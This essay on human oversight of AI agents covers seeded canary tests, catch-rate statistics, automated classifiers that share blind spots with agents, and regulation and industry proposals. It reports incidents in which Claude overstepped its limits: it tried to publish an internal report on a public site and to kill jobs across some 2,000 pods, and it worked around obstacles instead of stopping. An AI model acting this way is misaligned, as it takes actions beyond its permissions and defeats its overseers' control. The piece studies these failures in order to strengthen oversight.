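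How well the comparison with ships holds depends on which skills overseers still need. A ship's officer may have to take the helm at any moment, but a programmer may never again need to write a large program by hand. The skills worth practicing are those needed to judge an agent's work and to recover when it fails, such as finding a defect without AI, restoring a database from a backup, and running a service with the agents switched off. These exercises also show whether the backup works. An organization should also test whether its overseers are losing these skills instead of assuming that they are.

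### Give overseers the authority and time to stop work

The officer in charge of the Fitzgerald's watch rejected a junior officer's advice to slow down, and a sailor on the Fort Worth rushed a procedure to catch up on other work. People who oversee AI agents need permission to stop work without asking a manager first, and the delay must not count against them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Full separation is impractical when a developer uses a coding agent, because the developer is both user and overseer. A company can still require a second person to approve a few consequential actions, such as deleting customer records.

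Schedule pressure affects sailors and developers in much the same way, so the comparison is strong. Stopping an agent is usually less risky than stopping a ship, which can drift onto rocks.

### Measure the catch rate without outside help

Sailors and shore staff came aboard to prepare ships for inspection, so the results did not show what a ship's own crew could do. A company would make the same mistake if it tested oversight with its best reviewers during a quiet period. The test should use the usual people, tools and workload. If an automated check normally screens the work first, the company should measure what share of problems the check and the reviewers catch together, and how many of the check's misses the reviewers catch.

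This requirement is easier to meet with agents than on ships, because a company can change a prompt to see whether anyone notices, at almost no cost or risk, while the Navy cannot flood a compartment for the same test.

### Which decisions deserve a person

Someone who glances at 200 prompts a day for six seconds each spends 20 minutes on them. That would be enough time to spend ten minutes on each of two important decisions. An organization should choose decisions where a person has information the software lacks, or where a mistake would be permanent.

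| Decision | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| The plan for a consequential task | A person who knows what the task is for |
| Irreversible actions, such as a large payment | A person, and sometimes a second |
| Unusual cases that the automated check cannot settle | A person, with the reason for the doubt |
| Routine commands | An automated check |
| Use of data or systems the task does not require | An access limit |
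| Changes to code | Tests and a saved earlier version, then review before release |

The person should get an explanation with each unusual case, since people in Yan's experiment approved nearly half of the unauthorized actions described to them in neutral wording. For important decisions, Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not sway them.

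Access limits work even when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic describes two actions that the classifier stopped. In one case, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software), which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. If Claude had lacked permission to publish outside the company or delete other people's jobs, it could not have done either, even if the classifier had failed to block the attempts.

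People remove limits that get in their way. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users had at some point skipped all permission checks or turned off permission prompts for a shell command.

Reversible steps let an organization correct mistakes that nobody caught in time. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that reversing a step requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has acted on the outside world. An automatic kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. Organizations can make some otherwise permanent actions reversible for a while, for example by holding payments for an hour or moving deleted files to a folder that empties after a month.

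### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

The main objection to automated checks is that they may fail on the same cases as the agent. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, shares this concern in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He encourages companies to use models to test one another but warns that companies can end up with "nested black boxes," in which one opaque model monitors another.

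A second check helps less when it misses the same harmful actions as the first. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and the first check stops 900. A second check that also stops 90 percent would let through only 10 of the remaining 100 if its misses were unrelated to the first check's, but all 100 if both checks missed exactly the same actions. An organization can measure this overlap by running the second check on failures that the first one missed.

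Defenders of automated checks reply that people miss more than the checks do. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. This is a convincing reason to prefer the classifier for routine approval, even if it has blind spots.

However, the experiment was a weak test of shared blind spots. A checker built from a similar model is most likely to err on actions that the agent itself judged reasonable, but the experiment replaced the agent's commands with dangerous ones it had not chosen. The best protection is therefore to add different kinds of safeguards, such as access limits that ordinary software enforces, and human oversight of the few decisions where an error would be worst.

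### How to run a seeded test

A seeded test measures whether overseers catch a known failure placed harmlessly in their ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues call such failures canaries. For permission prompts, the organization can copy Anthropic's method and change only the text the overseer sees. For finished code, someone outside the review team can keep a list of the planted defects, and software can block the release until all of them are removed.

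The overseer passes only by stopping or correcting the failure. Saying that something looks odd is not enough if the work then goes ahead. The organization should also count how much good work the overseer rejects.

Suppose an overseer catches 18 of 20 failures. The observed rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. Twenty failures are too few to reliably distinguish an excellent overseer from one who misses almost a third. If the overseer caught 180 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 85 to 94 percent.

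To show with 95 percent confidence that the catch rate is above 95 percent, an overseer must catch all 59 of 59. Someone with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would do this with probability

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048,

which is just under 5 percent. With 58 planted failures, the probability would be 0.051, slightly too high. This calculation asks only whether the rate is high enough, so it allows the whole 5 percent chance of error on one side, while the interval for 18 of 20 splits it between two.

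The same method gives the number of planted failures needed for other targets.

| Catch rate to exceed | Planted failures if the overseer misses none | If the overseer misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even an overseer who catches 99 percent of failures has only a 55 percent chance of catching all 59 planted failures. The organization should therefore decide before the test how many failures to plant and how many misses to allow. If it keeps adding failures until the overseer passes, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

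These formulas also assume that each planted failure is a separate test. Planting 59 versions of the same mistake shows little more than whether the overseer knows about that mistake.

### Why planted failures must resemble real ones

Suppose an overseer catches 95 percent of obvious failures, such as a command to erase a whole disk, and 30 percent of subtle ones, such as a command that names the wrong folder. If 90 percent of the planted failures are obvious, the measured catch rate will be

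0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, or about 89 percent.

If only 30 percent of real failures are obvious, the true rate is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.495, or about 50 percent.

Planting more failures of the same kinds would make the result more precise but no more accurate. The best source of other kinds to plant is the organization's own record of incidents and near misses, especially those it found late. That record leaves out failures nobody has noticed yet, so the measured detection rate may still be too high.

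Planted failures should also be about as rare as real ones, because people are better at noticing failures when they are common. This makes testing slow. With one planted failure per 1,000 prompts and 200 prompts a day, a single overseer would need 295 working days to see 59. Ten overseers could finish in about 30 days, but their average result could hide one careless person. Planting one per 100 prompts would cut the time for a single overseer to 30 days, but could make the overseer look better than usual. An organization could test at both rates to see whether overseers catch a smaller share of failures when they are rarer.

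Overseers may also learn to recognize the tests. If planted defects always arrive on Mondays or in one style of code, people will learn to catch those and little else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure can become a target. They also warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. They suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining.

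Responding to failed drills is essential. The Bonhomme Richard's crew failed 14 fire drills in a row before the fire, but the Navy did not correct the problem in time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main rule on human oversight, does not apply yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will take effect on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that affect access to education, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. EU governments gave final approval to these later dates on June 29, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, generally exempts systems already in use by those dates unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

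The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, override its output and stop it in a safe state. These requirements cover much of what an overseer needs in order to notice a problem, understand it and act.

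The organization using the system has fewer duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act makes providers design oversight measures and describe them in instructions, but does not clearly require the organizations using the systems to carry out complex measures. They also note that Article 14 will not apply to the many agents that will not count as high-risk.

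Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires a seeded test. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence, and "necessary support" could include enough staff and time. Until a regulator or court reads them that way, a company could plausibly comply by providing a stop button and assigning a trained person, without learning how many failures that person catches.

Article 14 does set a minimum number of reviewers for one use, remote biometric identification, which recognizes people from a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organization acts on it. The rule doesn't require measuring how often they catch false matches, and lawmakers can waive it for policing and border control.

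### Microsoft's draft code

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, head of the company's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027, Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Microsoft asked the public for comments before revising it.

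Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). It also puts human control ahead of finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). If models obeyed, this would prevent incidents like those at Anthropic in which Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

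These provisions place duties on the model and help mainly with the later steps of oversight. A model that accepts shutdown is easier to stop, but someone must first notice a reason to stop it. Visible reasoning may help with noticing, if the reasoning is accurate and somebody reads it. None of the provisions requires proof that people catch the model's failures. Microsoft could find that a model obeys a stop command in 1,000 out of 1,000 tests and still not know how often an overseer would give the command when it was needed.

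### Nadella's proposal to treat models as insiders

Nadella's essay, published on October 10, 2026, proposes that companies treat AI models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. A company gives such an employee an identity and limited privileges, and records their activity, rather than relying on good character alone. Nadella wants access controls kept outside the model, where it cannot tamper with them.

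Nadella proposed an emergency brake that would always let an authorized person stop an AI model partway through a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also called for tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*).

This proposal comes closest of the three to demanding proof, because it calls for outside audits and limits that companies can test. But the evidence would mostly show whether the agent is contained. An auditor could confirm that an agent cannot open the payroll database and that the brake works, without checking whether anyone would notice the agent misusing a database it is allowed to open. The comparison with insiders is apt, because employees with legitimate access pose the same problem. Adding a seeded test to the audit would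 check whether anyone notices such misuse.

The proposal has no legal force. Microsoft sells AI agents and security software, so it would benefit if companies adopted this approach, though that does not make the advice wrong.

### Can human oversight scale?

Some people conclude that human oversight cannot keep up with agents and should give way to automation. The arithmetic supports this view for approving individual actions. If 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour and a person spends six seconds reviewing each one, the company needs 167 people working without a break. Twice as many agents would need twice as many people, and the evidence suggests that most reviewers would still approve a dangerous command. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

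A stronger version of the argument is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make agents do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that some failures will remain because agents must serve people whose needs conflict. Their reply is sound for decisions today, but it does not show that people will always be better than software at any particular kind of check. As models improve, people may add nothing to the catch rate in more and more kinds of decision. An organization can find out by measuring the automated check's catch rate with and without a person. If the two rates are the same, it can move the person elsewhere.

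Another flaw in the argument is that some oversight work does not grow with the number of actions. Testing with 59 planted failures is enough to show a catch rate above 95 percent whether the agents take a thousand actions or a hundred million, provided that the planted failures represent the real ones. Setting an access limit takes about as long for 1,000 identical agents as for one. On ships, engineers similarly stopped keeping watch beside the engines all night but stayed aboard to answer alarms and make repairs.

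Spot checks will almost never catch very rare disastrous actions. If one action in a million is disastrous, a person who reviews 1,000 actions at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of seeing one. Organizations therefore have to prevent such actions with access limits or require approval for that kind of action every time.

People would therefore give up most routine approval, but they would still have to do the following:

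- decide what the agents are for, which risks are acceptable and which actions no agent may take
- approve the few plans and irreversible actions that depend on knowledge the software lacks
- plant failures to test the automated checks, and investigate real failures that the checks missed
- stop the agents when the checks themselves seem to be failing
- repair the damage, tell the people it affected and answer for it

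Automation can help with all of these. For example, software can suggest new failures to plant, but if it comes from the same model as the agent and the checker, it may leave out the failures that both would miss. Someone has to add cases from other sources, such as customer complaints and other companies' accidents.
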